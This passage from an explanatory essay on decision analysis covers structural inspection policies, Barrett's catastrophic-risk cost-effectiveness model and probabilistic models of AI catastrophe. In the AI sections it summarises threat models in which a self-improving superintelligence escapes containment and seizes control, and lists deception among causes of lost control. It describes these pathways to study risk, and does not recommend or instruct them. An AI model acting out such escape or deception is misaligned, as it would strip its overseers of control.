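To value a different measurement, the program keeps the same draws and costs and fits new curves with the new quantity as x. An analyst can therefore compare a dozen possible studies of a levee without rerunning the main simulation. An analyst can also avoid repeating work when the diagram is small enough to solve exactly, because the calculations with and without the extra information arc share many steps. In *Incremental computation of the value of perfect information in stepwise-decomposable influence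 diagrams*, Zhang, Qi and Poole (1993) reuse intermediate results from the original diagram when they solve the one with the extra arc.

### Searching over simple rules

The authority with the sensor could also choose a policy without the curve. "Hire the barrier if the reading is above c" is a complete policy for any number c, so the program can simulate it without estimating a conditional expectation. Its expected cost is 2c⁵ + 2.3(1 − c), which is lowest at c = 0.69. A program that tried many values of c on the same draws would find roughly this value of c.

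In general, the analyst writes a rule S_w with a few adjustable numbers w and searches for the numbers with the lowest expected cost:

$$w^*=\arg\min_w\,E[\,C\mid S_w\,]$$

This works for any number of stages, because a single layer of draws is enough to evaluate each rule. But the search can only find policies of the form the analyst chose.

Engineers often use such rules to plan the inspection and repair of structures that wear out. A very simple rule for machine bearings, included in *Planning or Learning* (2026), is to repair any bearing that reaches a critical condition, starting with the one closest to failure. Other rules use a forecast of how long a part will last. *Leaf It to Renewal* (2025) and *Branching out* (2026) adjust these rules to minimise the long-run cost per unit of time, and *Branching out* extends them to systems that fail if any one component fails. Because these systems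 have no planned end date, the best policy is the same at every time step, so there are fewer numbers to choose.

*Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems* (Bismut and Straub, 2021) uses an influence diagram for a steel frame like those that support offshore wind turbines. Fatigue cracks can grow at 22 places along the frame's welds over a service life of 40 years. Each year there are three possible actions at each place, which makes over 31 billion combinations. The cracks are correlated, so finding one raises the probability of cracks at the other places.

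Bismut and Straub build on work that Luque and Straub published in 2019. Luque and Straub had compared selected plans for a whole structure and shown that planning each component separately can give much worse results, but they hadn't searched systematically for the best plan. Bismut and Straub do this for a rule with four numbers:

- the number of years between inspection campaigns
- the yearly probability of failure that triggers an extra campaign
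- the number of places to inspect in each campaign
- an exponent that sets how much priority goes to places whose failure would most endanger the whole frame

The inspectors repair every crack they find. A campaign costs 1, plus 0.1 for each place inspected and 0.3 for each repair. The collapse of the frame costs 3,000. Bismut and Straub discount future costs at 2% a year.

The program searches with the cross-entropy method. It draws sets of the four numbers at random, simulates one inspection history for each set, and keeps the sets with the lowest costs. It then draws new sets from a distribution closer to the ones it kept, and repeats. One history is a very noisy measure of a rule's cost, so the program fits a smooth surface through all the results and finds its lowest point. Collapse is so rare that simulating it would take far too many draws, so the program instead calculates the probability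 of collapse given each simulated inspection history. Even so, the roughly 1,600 histories took over 500 hours of processor time.

The rule at the lowest point had a campaign every seven years, nine places per campaign and a trigger of about 0.2% a year. On 200 fresh histories, this rule cost 21.4 on average. A second rule, with a trigger about ten times as high, averaged 20.1, so Bismut and Straub adopted it. They recognise that the two costs are similar and that the trigger has little effect. Of the 20.1, the risk of collapse accounts for 13.0, campaigns for 3.3, inspections of individual places for 3.0 and repairs for 0.8.

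The rule can change during the 40 years. In the example, the first campaign takes place in year 7 and finds no cracks, so Bismut and Straub update the probabilities and search for a new rule. The new rule has a campaign every nine years and lowers the expected cost of the remaining years from 16.9 to 15.9. With exact calculations, planning again can never raise the expected cost, because the owner could keep the old rule. But these estimates come from a fitted surface, and the first surface had a standard error of about 5% at its lowest point, nearly as large as this saving of 6%. Bismut and Straub expect larger savings after more surprising inspection results.

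### How much better the best policy is

To measure how much worse a simple rule performs than the best policy, researchers need a problem small enough to solve almost exactly. They usually describe it as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a system moves between hidden states, the decision maker sees only imperfect evidence of them, and each action affects costs and future states. An influence diagram that repeats the same slice for every year can describe the same problem.

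The solution is a policy that depends on the belief, which is the current probability of each hidden state. Bayes' rule updates the belief after every action and observation. The belief contains everything useful in the history, so the policy doesn't need a separate entry for each possible history. The original levee has only two conditions, so its belief is a single number p, the probability that the levee is weak. When only the reinforcement decision is left, reinforcing costs 4 and leaving the levee alone costs 1 + 19p. Plotted against p, these costs are two lines, and the best policy chooses the action whose line is lower. Later decisions add more lines, and with more states the lines become planes. Point-based solvers keep the problem manageable by calculating the best plan only for a sample of the beliefs that could arise.

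*Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Components* (Morato, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2020) compares POMDP policies with simple rules for a single component that may crack over 30 years. The rules schedule inspections either at a fixed interval or whenever the yearly probability of failure reaches a threshold. In the first three rows of the table, the rules prescribe a repair as soon as an inspection detects a crack. The rules' costs are averages over simulations using the best interval or threshold.

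| Cost of inspection, repair and failure | POMDP | Fixed interval | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 100 and 10,000 | 58.35 | 69.02 | 64.81 |
| 1, 10 and 100 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1, 50 and 1,000 | 12.45 | 16.28 | 16.43 |
| 1, 50 and 1,000, with repair only after two detections in a row | 12.45 | 14.17 | 13.29 |

When failure is cheap, the best plan is never to inspect, and the simple rules lead to the same plan. In the other cases, simple rules that call for a repair after one detection cost 11% to 32% more than the POMDP policy, which often calls for a second inspection before a repair. This makes sense when an inspection costs 1, a repair costs 50 and the inspection is sometimes wrong. After seeing this pattern, Morato and colleagues added it to the simple rules, which reduced the gap to between 7% and 14%. Much of the extra cost therefore came from a poor choice of rule, and solving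 a small version of a problem can show engineers how to write a better rule.

In a more detailed version, engineers can choose between two inspection methods and two kinds of repair. The POMDP policy has an expected cost of 12.26, while the simple rules have expected costs of 13.66 to 18.08, which are 11% to 47% higher. However, Bismut and Straub cite earlier studies of single components in which simple rules came very close to the POMDP solution. The size of the gap evidently depends on the costs and on how well the rule suits them.

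For a single component, there may be no reason to use a simple rule. The POMDP solver that Morato and colleagues used found a better policy than their rules in under a second, although its model had 14,880 states. But the solver has to be given the right time horizon. In the case where failure is cheap, a policy they computed for a component with no end date cost 2.50 over 30 years, 11% more than never inspecting.

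### Systems with several components

The number of states multiplies with each added component. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied four components, the most their POMDP solver could handle. Each component can be undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and at each step it can be left alone, inspected or repaired. The system works as long as a required number of components work.

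Three numbers define the simple rule: the time between inspections, how many components to inspect, and how much damage calls for a repair. Bhustali and colleagues tried every combination and simulated each one 100,000 times. They also used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error in a simulated system. In the version shown here, a separate learning program, or agent, controls each component and receives only the evidence about that component. For each case, the table gives the best of several learning methods, each trained ten times.

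| Components that must work | Near-optimal POMDP | Best separate agents | Best simple rule | Extra cost of the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 50.4 | 53.6 | 70.2 | 39% |
| 2 of 4 | 138.6 | 144.3 | 159.3 | 15% |
| 3 of 4 | 303.9 | 309.2 | 358.5 | 18% |
| 4 of 4 | 747.5 | 746.6 | 913.0 | 22% |

The true gaps may be larger, because the POMDP solver's approximate lower bound on the cost of any policy is only 43.7 when one working component is enough.

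The near-optimal policy in this case maintains two components and lets the other two, which are expensive to repair, decay. The simple rule does worst in this case, probably because it gives inspection priority to the components most likely to have failed, which can be the ones that should be abandoned.

Separate agents match the POMDP policy when all four components must work, because each agent then has a clear reason to repair its own. They have more trouble when one component can stand in for another. Suppose two components have failed, repairing either costs 3, and the system fails, at a cost of 100, unless at least one works. Repairing exactly one is best. Some learning methods score each agent's action separately and add the scores. A repair gains 97 if the other agent doesn't repair and loses 3 if it does, so the average gain is 47 when the two are equally likely. Both agents therefore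 repair, and the owner pays 6 instead of 3. Bhustali and colleagues prove that methods of this kind can't represent the best joint choice here.

Large systems have no known near-optimal solution to compare with, so researchers usually compare learned policies with simple rules. *IMP-MARL* (Leroy, 2023) tests systems with up to 100 agents. Methods in which agents share information during training but act separately afterwards beat expert rules in most cases. The rules may be poor, however, so this doesn't show how close the learned policies are to the optimum. *Multi-Stage Stochastic Optimization and Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Dynamic Inspection of Infrastructure* (Estrada-Garcia and Shen, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with a mathematical optimisation method for sending inspection vehicles to components that may fail. On larger problems, reinforcement learning often found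 the cheaper policy when computing time was short. With more time, the optimisation method found cheaper policies and also bounded how much better any other policy could be.

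## Published models of global catastrophes, including those from AI

Modern civilisation has never collapsed, so the numbers in a model of global catastrophe come largely from judgment, whereas engineers who plan inspections can learn from the cracks and failures of earlier structures. In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) builds a model of global catastrophic risk (GCR) that is small enough to check by hand. He uses it to compare tracking asteroids with stockpiling food, and to estimate the value of doing research before choosing between them.

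### Asteroids, dark comets and nuclear war

The model has three causes of catastrophe: bright asteroids, dark comets and nuclear war. Telescopes can find bright asteroids long before they hit. Dark comets, known as Damocloids, reflect so little light that astronomers may not see one until it is heading straight for the Earth. Barrett arranges the three causes in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a given outcome. Any one cause is enough here, so the total yearly probability is

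$$p=1-\prod_j(1-p_j)\approx\sum_j p_j$$

The sum is almost exact because the probabilities are small. Barrett then adds a decision node for each protective measure, with arrows to the risks it reduces, as in an influence diagram.

A programme to track and redirect asteroids would cost $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion in all, and would reduce only the risk from bright asteroids. A year's food for seven billion people, at about $0.70 a day each, would cost $1,800 billion. It would reduce all three risks, because a large impact and a nuclear war would both ruin harvests. Barrett assumes that each measure prevents between 10% and 90% of the catastrophes it applies to, with every value equally likely, so the mean is 50%.

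| Cause | Prior for the yearly probability of catastrophe | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Bright asteroids | Triangular(0.5, 1, 2) × 0.15 ÷ 300,000 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Dark comets | Triangular(0.5, 1, 2) × Uniform(0, 4) ÷ 300,000 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Nuclear war | Triangular(0, 0.0001, 0.001) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

An asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 300,000 years. Astronomers have found about 85% of the bright ones, and none of those is likely to hit in the next century, so about 15% of the risk remains. Dark comets may be negligible or several times as dangerous. The triangular factor in the first two rows allows for an error of about a factor of two. Barrett bases his "extremely simple estimate" for nuclear war loosely on the literature, and he treats every such war as a global catastrophe.

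### The cost-effectiveness figures by hand

Barrett measures cost-effectiveness as the reduction in the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar spent. He ran the model in Analytica with 10,000 Latin hypercube draws, but the averages don't require any sampling. The costs are fixed and each reduction is a product of independent factors, so the means of the priors give the exact answer. For tracking, it is

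$$\frac{0.5\times5.8\times10^{-7}}{7.5\times10^{9}}=3.9\times10^{-17}$$

For stockpiles, it is

$$\frac{0.5\times(5.8\times10^{-7}+7.8\times10^{-6}+3.7\times10^{-4})}{1.8\times10^{12}}=1.0\times10^{-16}$$

Leaving out nuclear war reduces the figure for stockpiles to 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Barrett's published averages, which he rounds to one digit, are the same:

| Nuclear war included? | Tracking | Stockpiles | Both |
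|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| No | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

When the analysis excludes nuclear war, tracking is about 17 times as cost-effective as stockpiles. Including nuclear war makes stockpiles about 2.7 times as cost-effective as tracking, and nuclear war accounts for 98% of the risk that stockpiles reduce.

The result therefore depends on the nuclear prior, and mostly on its upper end. Stockpiles are more cost-effective than tracking if the mean yearly probability of nuclear war is above 0.00013. Since the mean is the average of the prior's three numbers, the condition for an upper end u is

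$$\frac{0+0.0001+u}{3}>0.00013,\qquad\text{or about } u>0.0003$$

Barrett sets the upper end of the probability at 0.001. Tracking would have been the better option if he had chosen 0.00025 and kept the other two numbers, or if the probability were exactly 0.0001, the value he considers most likely.

Historical evidence is of limited use in estimating this number. *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2019) describes a collection of 60 incidents that may have threatened to turn into nuclear war, from a crisis over Iranian Azerbaijan in 1946 to a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. Scholars disagree about how close these incidents came to war, so the collection doesn't settle whether the upper end should be 0.001 or 0.0003.

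The net cost of the food is also uncertain. Barrett notes that people can eat the stockpiled food when fresh supplies replace it, so it keeps most of its value. If the net cost were below about $110 billion instead of $1,800 billion, stockpiles would be more cost-effective than tracking even without nuclear war.

### What a ratio leaves out

The ratio of risk reduction to cost doesn't show how much risk a measure removes in total. If nuclear war is excluded, stockpiles have a lower ratio than tracking, because they remove 14 times as much risk but cost 240 times as much. If nuclear war is included, they remove over 600 times as much risk as tracking. Someone who cares about the total risk may reasonably prefer the measure that removes more of it, even if its ratio is lower.

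Choosing the highest ratio also rules out buying both measures, even if both are clearly worth their price. Adding the less cost-effective measure pulls the combined ratio below that of the better measure alone.

Barrett proposes making a series of decisions, buying the most cost-effective measure first, then the next, until the money runs out or the risk is low enough. This works well when there are many small measures, but it can go badly wrong when there are a few large ones. For example, if nuclear war is out of scope and the budget is exactly $1,800 billion, following the rule means buying tracking first, which leaves too little for the full food stockpile. Buying the stockpile instead would have removed 14 times as much risk. The problem disappears if the buyer can choose a slightly smaller stockpile.

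Barrett uses ratios to avoid putting a price on a global catastrophe. Published estimates of the value of preventing one range from $10 billion to infinity. But without a price or a fixed budget, the ratios aren't enough to tell whether either measure is worth buying. If both measures work for 30 years and we ignore discounting, then with nuclear war included, stockpiles cost about $320 trillion per catastrophe prevented and tracking costs about $860 trillion. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, cite $600 trillion as the lowest published value of preventing human extinction. Only stockpiles are worth buying at that value, and neither measure is worth buying at $10 billion.

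*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) estimates the monetary benefit of halving all catastrophic risks that are not purely natural over the next century, and finds it substantial. But it doesn't compare particular measures, such as food and telescopes, so it can't be used to choose between them.

### How much research would be worth

With nuclear war included, stockpiles are more cost-effective than tracking in 80% of Barrett's draws. Without nuclear war, tracking is more cost-effective in 99.9%. Research that revealed the true values could therefore change the choice. Barrett estimates that perfect information would be worth $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it.

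He defines the value of research, w, as the cost at which research would no longer improve the expected cost-effectiveness:

$$E\!\left[\frac{\Delta_b}{c_b}\right]=E\!\left[\frac{\Delta_a}{c_a+w}\right]$$

Here Δ is the reduction in risk and c is the cost of the best measure, before (b) or after (a) research. To solve for w, Barrett replaces the average of each quotient with a quotient of averages. He argues that this is valid because the risks and costs have zero covariance.

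The average of the quotients of benefit and cost can differ from the quotient of their averages even when their covariance is zero. Suppose a measure always provides 6 units of benefit and costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The covariance is zero because the benefit never varies, but the average of the quotients is (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and the quotient of the averages is 6/2 = 3. In Barrett's problem, the covariance isn't zero once research can change the choice. A decision maker with perfect information spends $1,800 billion on food mainly when the risk of nuclear war is high, which is also when the food prevents the most catastrophes.

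Barrett then gathers the separate averages back into one:

$$w=E\!\left[c_b\,\frac{\Delta_a}{\Delta_b}-c_a\right]$$

This step isn't valid in general, and it changes the answer greatly. With nuclear war included, applying the last formula draw by draw gives about $2 billion, which matches the published figure, while the quotient of averages gives roughly $300 billion. Under the quotient of averages, research saves almost all of the $1,800 billion in a fifth of the draws and gives up only about 5% of the expected risk reduction. With nuclear war excluded, the quotient of averages gives research a negative value, which can't be right because a decision maker can always ignore free information.

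The $400 million estimate is also imprecise, because it comes from the 0.1% of draws in which stockpiles beat tracking, or about ten out of 10,000. A random error of a third or more would not be surprising. Latin hypercube sampling doesn't reduce this error much, because these draws need an unusual combination of several inputs.

### What a sequential version would need

Barrett's paper includes a general decision tree in which someone first decides whether to do research and then whether to reduce the risk. His numerical example omits this order, and he acknowledges that the framework doesn't account for budgets or the sequence of decisions.

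A sequential version would have a decision node for the study, a chance node for its report, and an information arc from the report to the stockpile decision. The analyst would also have to specify how accurate the study is, how long it takes, how much money remains, and how large the loss from a catastrophe would be.

If a catastrophe costs $600 trillion and the horizon is 30 years, food stockpiles are worth buying when the yearly probability of nuclear war is above 0.00019. Under Barrett's prior, there is a 27% chance that the probability is lower. A study that revealed the exact probability would prevent the purchase in those cases, which makes the study worth about $185 billion. But the stockpiles prevent expected losses of about $110 billion a year, so if nobody buys food until the study is finished, a two-year study costs more in delay than it can save. Barrett's formula leaves out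 this delay and gives the study the same value however long it takes.

The order would matter for comets too. Barrett assumes that a redirection programme can't stop dark comets without a further investment in finding them. An infrared survey could therefore make redirection more valuable, even if the survey prevented nothing by itself.

A fuller model would also have to include measures that reduce one catastrophic risk but increase another. Baum's example is nuclear power, which can limit global warming but may help more countries acquire nuclear weapons. Restricting AI might prevent people from losing control of it, but could mean losing some of its benefits, including help against other catastrophes. An analyst can represent such a measure by drawing arrows from it to both risks.

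### From pathways to probabilities for AI

Fault trees were also the starting point for one of the early models of AI risk. An artificial superintelligence would be an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, examine how one might emerge from an AI that repeatedly improves itself, and then seize control from humanity. A catastrophe requires six conditions:

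- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Someone builds an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Five decision nodes represent review boards for risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of AIs, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. The arrows from each node show where that intervention might help. For example, a review board could stop a dangerous project or require containment. But the variables can only be true or false, and the diagram assigns no costs to the interventions, so it can't be used to rank them.

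Even the logic of Barrett and Baum's model is partly unsettled. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before launch, but they don't know whether one is enough or all four are necessary, so they mark the connection between them "AND/OR?". If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that safety fails is about 6% when one success is enough and about 94% when all four must succeed. Better estimates of the four probabilities would help little until someone settled the logic.

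Multiplying the probabilities of the six conditions as though they were independent would also be a mistake. Building the first self-improving AI earlier might make its progress slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to work out how to give it safe goals. A quantitative version would need a node for the date the AI is built, with arrows to both containment and safe goals.

Barrett and Baum discuss decisions more directly in the chapter where they cite the $600 trillion. One option is relinquishment, or giving up the development of superintelligence. It might greatly reduce the risk, but enforcement could be expensive and society would lose the technology's benefits. Safety research would cost much less, so they suggest it could be more cost-effective, depending on the details. They give no figures for either option.

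This comparison has the same problem of scale as the one between tracking and food. In a hypothetical case, research costs 1 and removes 1% of the risk, while relinquishment costs 1,000 and removes 80%. Research is 12.5 times as cost-effective but leaves 99% of the risk in place. The chapter also discusses what the value node should contain, since a superintelligence's interests might count if it were sentient.

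*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) covers much more of the debate. It maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about how advanced AI might arise, whether safety research could help, and how control might fail. The software can accept probability estimates, but the map is the main product. Its arrows show which beliefs should affect which others, but they don't always run from cause to effect. Anyone using the map to compare actions would first have to check the direction of the arrows, because changing an effect doesn't change its cause.

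### Six uncertain probabilities

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from the same project, does calculate a risk. It uses an argument by Joe Carlsmith that breaks an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six steps, such as whether people will be able to build the relevant systems and whether those systems will take over. Each step has a probability conditional on the earlier steps, and multiplying these gives the probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith's own estimate was 5%. Other researchers reviewed the argument in August 2022, and their estimates varied widely. In a distribution that the model fits to their estimates, half of the experts would put the risk below 1% and a tenth would put it above 15%. These estimates are now dated, but the model still illustrates how uncertainty about probabilities can mislead.

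As the uncertainty around Carlsmith's estimates grows, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%. The extra uncertainty shouldn't change a decision based on expected utility, because that depends on the mean risk, which can stay the same while the median falls. For example, if each of the six probabilities is 0.6, their product is 4.7%. If each is instead 0.3 or 0.9, with equal probability and independently of the others, the median product is only 2.0%, but the mean is still 4.7%.

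The effect on the median reverses if survival requires six successes. With the same numbers, the median probability of catastrophe rises from 95.3% to 98.0%, and the mean again stays the same.

Independence matters more. If one unknown factor made all six probabilities 0.3 together or 0.9 together, the mean product would be

$$\tfrac12\left(0.3^6+0.9^6\right)=26.6\%$$

That is almost six times 4.7%, although each probability still averages 0.6. The article acknowledges that the six estimates are probably correlated, but the model treats them as independent. Users can also add broader arguments, such as the poor record of technological forecasts, and choose how much weight to give them.

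The model has no decisions in it, so it can't be used to work out which policy would lower the probability of catastrophe most. The article recommends this kind of modelling partly because of its success in a dispute over old oil platforms off California, where 20 of 22 organisations eventually agreed on a plan. The oil-platform model, however, included specific options and objectives for people to discuss.

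### A narrow range from wide disagreements

A simulation from June 2026 estimates the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bow-tie diagram, which has the causes of an event on the left, the consequences on the right, and barriers on both sides. The six causes include self-improvement, deception and malicious use. The program multiplies each cause's probability by the probability that every barrier fails, and adds up the results. Using the means of the triangular priors, it calculates a 12.9% chance of losing control, close to the median of 12.8% from 1,000 random draws.

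The 5th to 95th percentile range is only 11.3% to 14.4%. It is this narrow because the model assumes that all the inputs vary independently, so high values for some inputs usually cancel low values for others. The result ranges from 8.2% when the probabilities of the six causes all take their lowest values to 17.9% when they all take their highest. This wider range is more believable, because experts who are pessimistic about one cause may well be pessimistic about the others. Many of the barrier estimates are also only inferences from general remarks in the literature.

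The simulation comes closer than earlier models of AI catastrophe to comparing actions, because it tests the effect of making the barriers work better. Stronger alignment techniques, which keep an AI doing what its developers intend, reduce the risk to about 11.5%. Better governance and better shutdown mechanisms each reduce it by about half as much. This ranking is of little use for deciding where to spend money, because the simulation assigns no costs to the improvements and bases their size on the width of the assumed range, not on what a given programme could achieve.

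### Newer models of misuse

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, examine nine kinds of cyberattack. Data on ordinary attacks already exist, so this is an easier place to start than extinction. For each kind of attack, the yearly harm is the product of four quantities:

$$\text{harm}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}$$

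The researchers first estimate these quantities for attackers with little or no help from AI. They then estimate how the quantities would change if the attackers had an AI with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of cybersecurity skills. Nine human experts gave estimates for one kind of attack. To cover more kinds, the researchers also had language models answer as experts. The models' estimates of probabilities were similar to the humans', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower. The models' estimates were also more confident, particularly about more capable AI.

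In seven of the nine cases, the AI available at the time increased the estimated harm. An AI that could reliably do every task in the two tests would increase it significantly further. Murray and colleagues sample all the quantities for one expert at a time and then combine the experts' results, so each expert's optimistic or pessimistic estimates stay together. The model of Carlsmith's argument does not do this.

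Murray and colleagues hope that defenders will use such models to set priorities, but advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. The models calculate harm as the product of four quantities, so halving any one of them halves the harm. Whether to deter attackers, block their attempts or limit the damage therefore depends on what each defence costs and how well it works. A defender would need decision nodes to compare these options, and the models have none. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the field as "still in its infancy".

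After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most work on catastrophic AI risks is still qualitative, which makes it hard to use for choosing between protective measures. They compare two current proposals, one that estimates the risk of particular scenarios, as Murray and colleagues do, and one that uses Bayesian networks to set limits on acceptable risk.

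Jackson and colleagues note that a Bayesian network can be updated with new evidence from capability tests, testers' attempts to break a system's safeguards, and real incidents. To turn such a network into a sequential decision model, an analyst would add the developer's choices, their costs, and information arcs to each choice from the evidence available before it. The model could then compare releasing an AI now with waiting for another test, as the levee model compares reinforcing at once with paying for a survey.

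## Rare events, picking the best estimate, and doubtful priors

Models of catastrophe often contain events with a probability of one in a million or less, which ordinary sampling almost always misses. Suppose a dam upstream of the levee has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any year, and a failure would cost 100 billion euros, so the expected cost is 100,000 euros a year. A program that draws 10,000 years has a 99% chance of drawing no failure and estimating the cost at zero. If it does draw a failure, its estimate is at least 10 million euros a year, a hundred times too high. In 99% of runs, the program would reject a device that costs 50,000 euros a year and makes failure impossible.

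The number of draws it takes to see an event of probability p even once grows in proportion to 1/p, as *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) points out. An accurate estimate takes many more. With m draws, the standard error as a share of p is

$$\frac{SE}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,m}}$$

For the dam, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 million draws. A Latin hypercube sample of 10,000 draws would still contain no failures 99% of the time.

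### Making the disaster common

Importance sampling, which Ortiz and Kaelbling used to value single actions, can also make a rare disaster common in the simulation. Suppose the dam fails only if all six of its spillway gates jam at once, and each gate jams independently with probability 0.1. The program can draw each jam with probability 0.5 instead, so that all six gates jam in about one draw in 64. It then gives each of these draws a weight, the true probability of the draw divided by the probability with which the program drew it:

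$$w=\left(\frac{0.1}{0.5}\right)^6=0.000064$$

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of draws. Its average is 0.000064/64, or one in a million, which is the true probability. A relative error of 10% now takes about 6,300 draws instead of 100 million. Sampling is unnecessary for six independent gates, but the same method works when floods, power cuts and poor maintenance make the gates' failures dependent and the exact calculation is hard.

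The sampling distribution must be able to produce every form of the disaster that the true distribution can (*Rare Event Simulation*, 2015). In practice, it must also produce each important form often enough. Suppose an earthquake with a yearly probability of three in a million would also destroy the dam, and the analyst forgets to make earthquakes more common in the simulation. The true probability of failure is then four in a million. But 97% of runs with 10,000 draws contain no earthquake, and those runs give an estimate of about one in a million, with a standard error of about 8%. The estimate looks precise but is only a quarter of the true value. The method is still unbiased, because the estimate in the remaining 3% of runs is on average about 25 times the true value. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) warns of this situation, in which many draws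 reach the disaster with moderate weights and the sample variance looks reassuring.

Changing too many probabilities is also a mistake. Suppose the diagram has 44 other yes-or-no nodes, each with a probability of 0.1, that have nothing to do with the dam. If the program raises all 50 probabilities to 0.5 and weights the draws to correct for this, a few draws have enormous weights and the rest barely affect the estimate. *Adaptive Reduced Multilevel Splitting* (2023) estimates how many draws importance sampling needs from how far the sampling distribution is from the target. By that measure, this program would need roughly 700 times as many draws as ordinary sampling. The analyst should change only the nodes that lead to the disaster, which requires knowing the routes to it in advance. A fault tree can help identify them, but it can't include a route nobody has thought of.

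### Losses with an unstable average

The size of a loss can cause as much trouble as its rarity. Many losses roughly follow a Pareto distribution:

$$P(X>x)=\left(\frac{\theta}{x}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad x\ge\theta$$

Here θ is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. A lower α means a heavier tail, so very large losses are more likely. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite if α is 1 or less, as Chen and Wang (2024) explain in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*.

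Suppose a levee breach costs at least 20 million euros, with a tail index of 1.25. The mean cost is 100 million, as in the levee table, but half of all breaches cost less than 35 million. Fewer than 1% of breaches cost over a billion, but these contribute 38% of the mean.

When the tail index α is between 1 and 2, the spread of a sum of n losses grows like n^(1/α), a result that *On total claim amount for marked Poisson cluster models* (2019) applies to insurance claims. The error of the average therefore shrinks like n^(1/α − 1). For α = 1.25 this is n^(−0.2), so halving the error takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many draws, compared with four times when the variance is finite. The usual standard error does not measure this error, because the standard deviation it estimates is infinite. The average is also usually too low. For α = 1.25 it falls below the true mean in about 80% of large samples, and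 a few huge losses in the other samples make up the difference.

A finite variance doesn't guarantee fast convergence either. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) calculates that an average of 543 observations from a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3 is only as stable as an average of 30 normally distributed observations. With a tail index of about 1.14, which corresponds to the "80/20" rule, reaching the same stability takes over a billion more observations than with the normal distribution.

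If the analyst knows the distribution, importance sampling solves the problem completely. The program can draw breach costs from a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.25 and give each cost x a weight of 100/x. Every weighted cost is then exactly 100. The real difficulty is that nobody knows the tail index. Chen and Wang describe a standard way to estimate it from the k largest observed losses, where X₁ is the largest:

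$$\hat\alpha=\left(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln X_j-\ln X_k\right)^{-1}$$

Analysts commonly estimate the tail index from the largest 1% to 5% of the data, which is at most 50 of 1,000 recorded losses. With 50 losses, an estimate of 1.25 has a standard error of about 0.18. Moving the index by one standard error in either direction puts the mean breach cost between 67 million and about 290 million.

Some published tail indices are below 1. Chen and Wang cite estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and cyberattacks, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. If the mean is infinite, the average of the draws grows without limit as the program runs, and the conditional value-at-risk can be infinite too. A percentile stays finite, but it doesn't measure how bad the cases beyond it are.

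No loss can exceed all the money in the world, so the analyst can cap the losses, but the cap then largely determines the mean loss. With a smallest loss of 1 million euros and a tail index of 0.7, the mean is 24 million euros under a cap of 1 billion and 208 million under a cap of 1 trillion.

Ten authorities with independent losses can usually reduce their risk by sharing the losses equally. But if the losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or less, their mean is infinite, and sharing makes each authority more likely to lose more than any given amount above the minimum. If losses are capped, sharing would reduce risk again in a large enough pool, but that pool might need to be much larger than ten.

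### Weitzman and Nordhaus on unlimited losses

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that catastrophic climate change has a heavy tail of this kind because people can learn only so much from limited data. He starts with a future change in consumption that follows a normal distribution. If its standard deviation is known, an outcome five standard deviations below the mean has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. If people have to estimate the standard deviation from ten observations, the distribution becomes a Student-t, and the probability rises to about one in 3,700. More data thins the tail, but with any finite amount it stays heavier than a normal distribution's.

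Weitzman then asks how much consumption society should give up today for one extra guaranteed unit in the future. With C for future consumption as a multiple of today's, η for relative risk aversion and β for the discount factor, the answer is

$$E[M]=\beta\,E\big[C^{-\eta}\big]$$

An extra unit is worth far more to people who have almost nothing. When the size of bad outcomes is measured on a logarithmic scale, their probability falls as a power of that size, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially with it. The value rises faster than the probability falls, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite.

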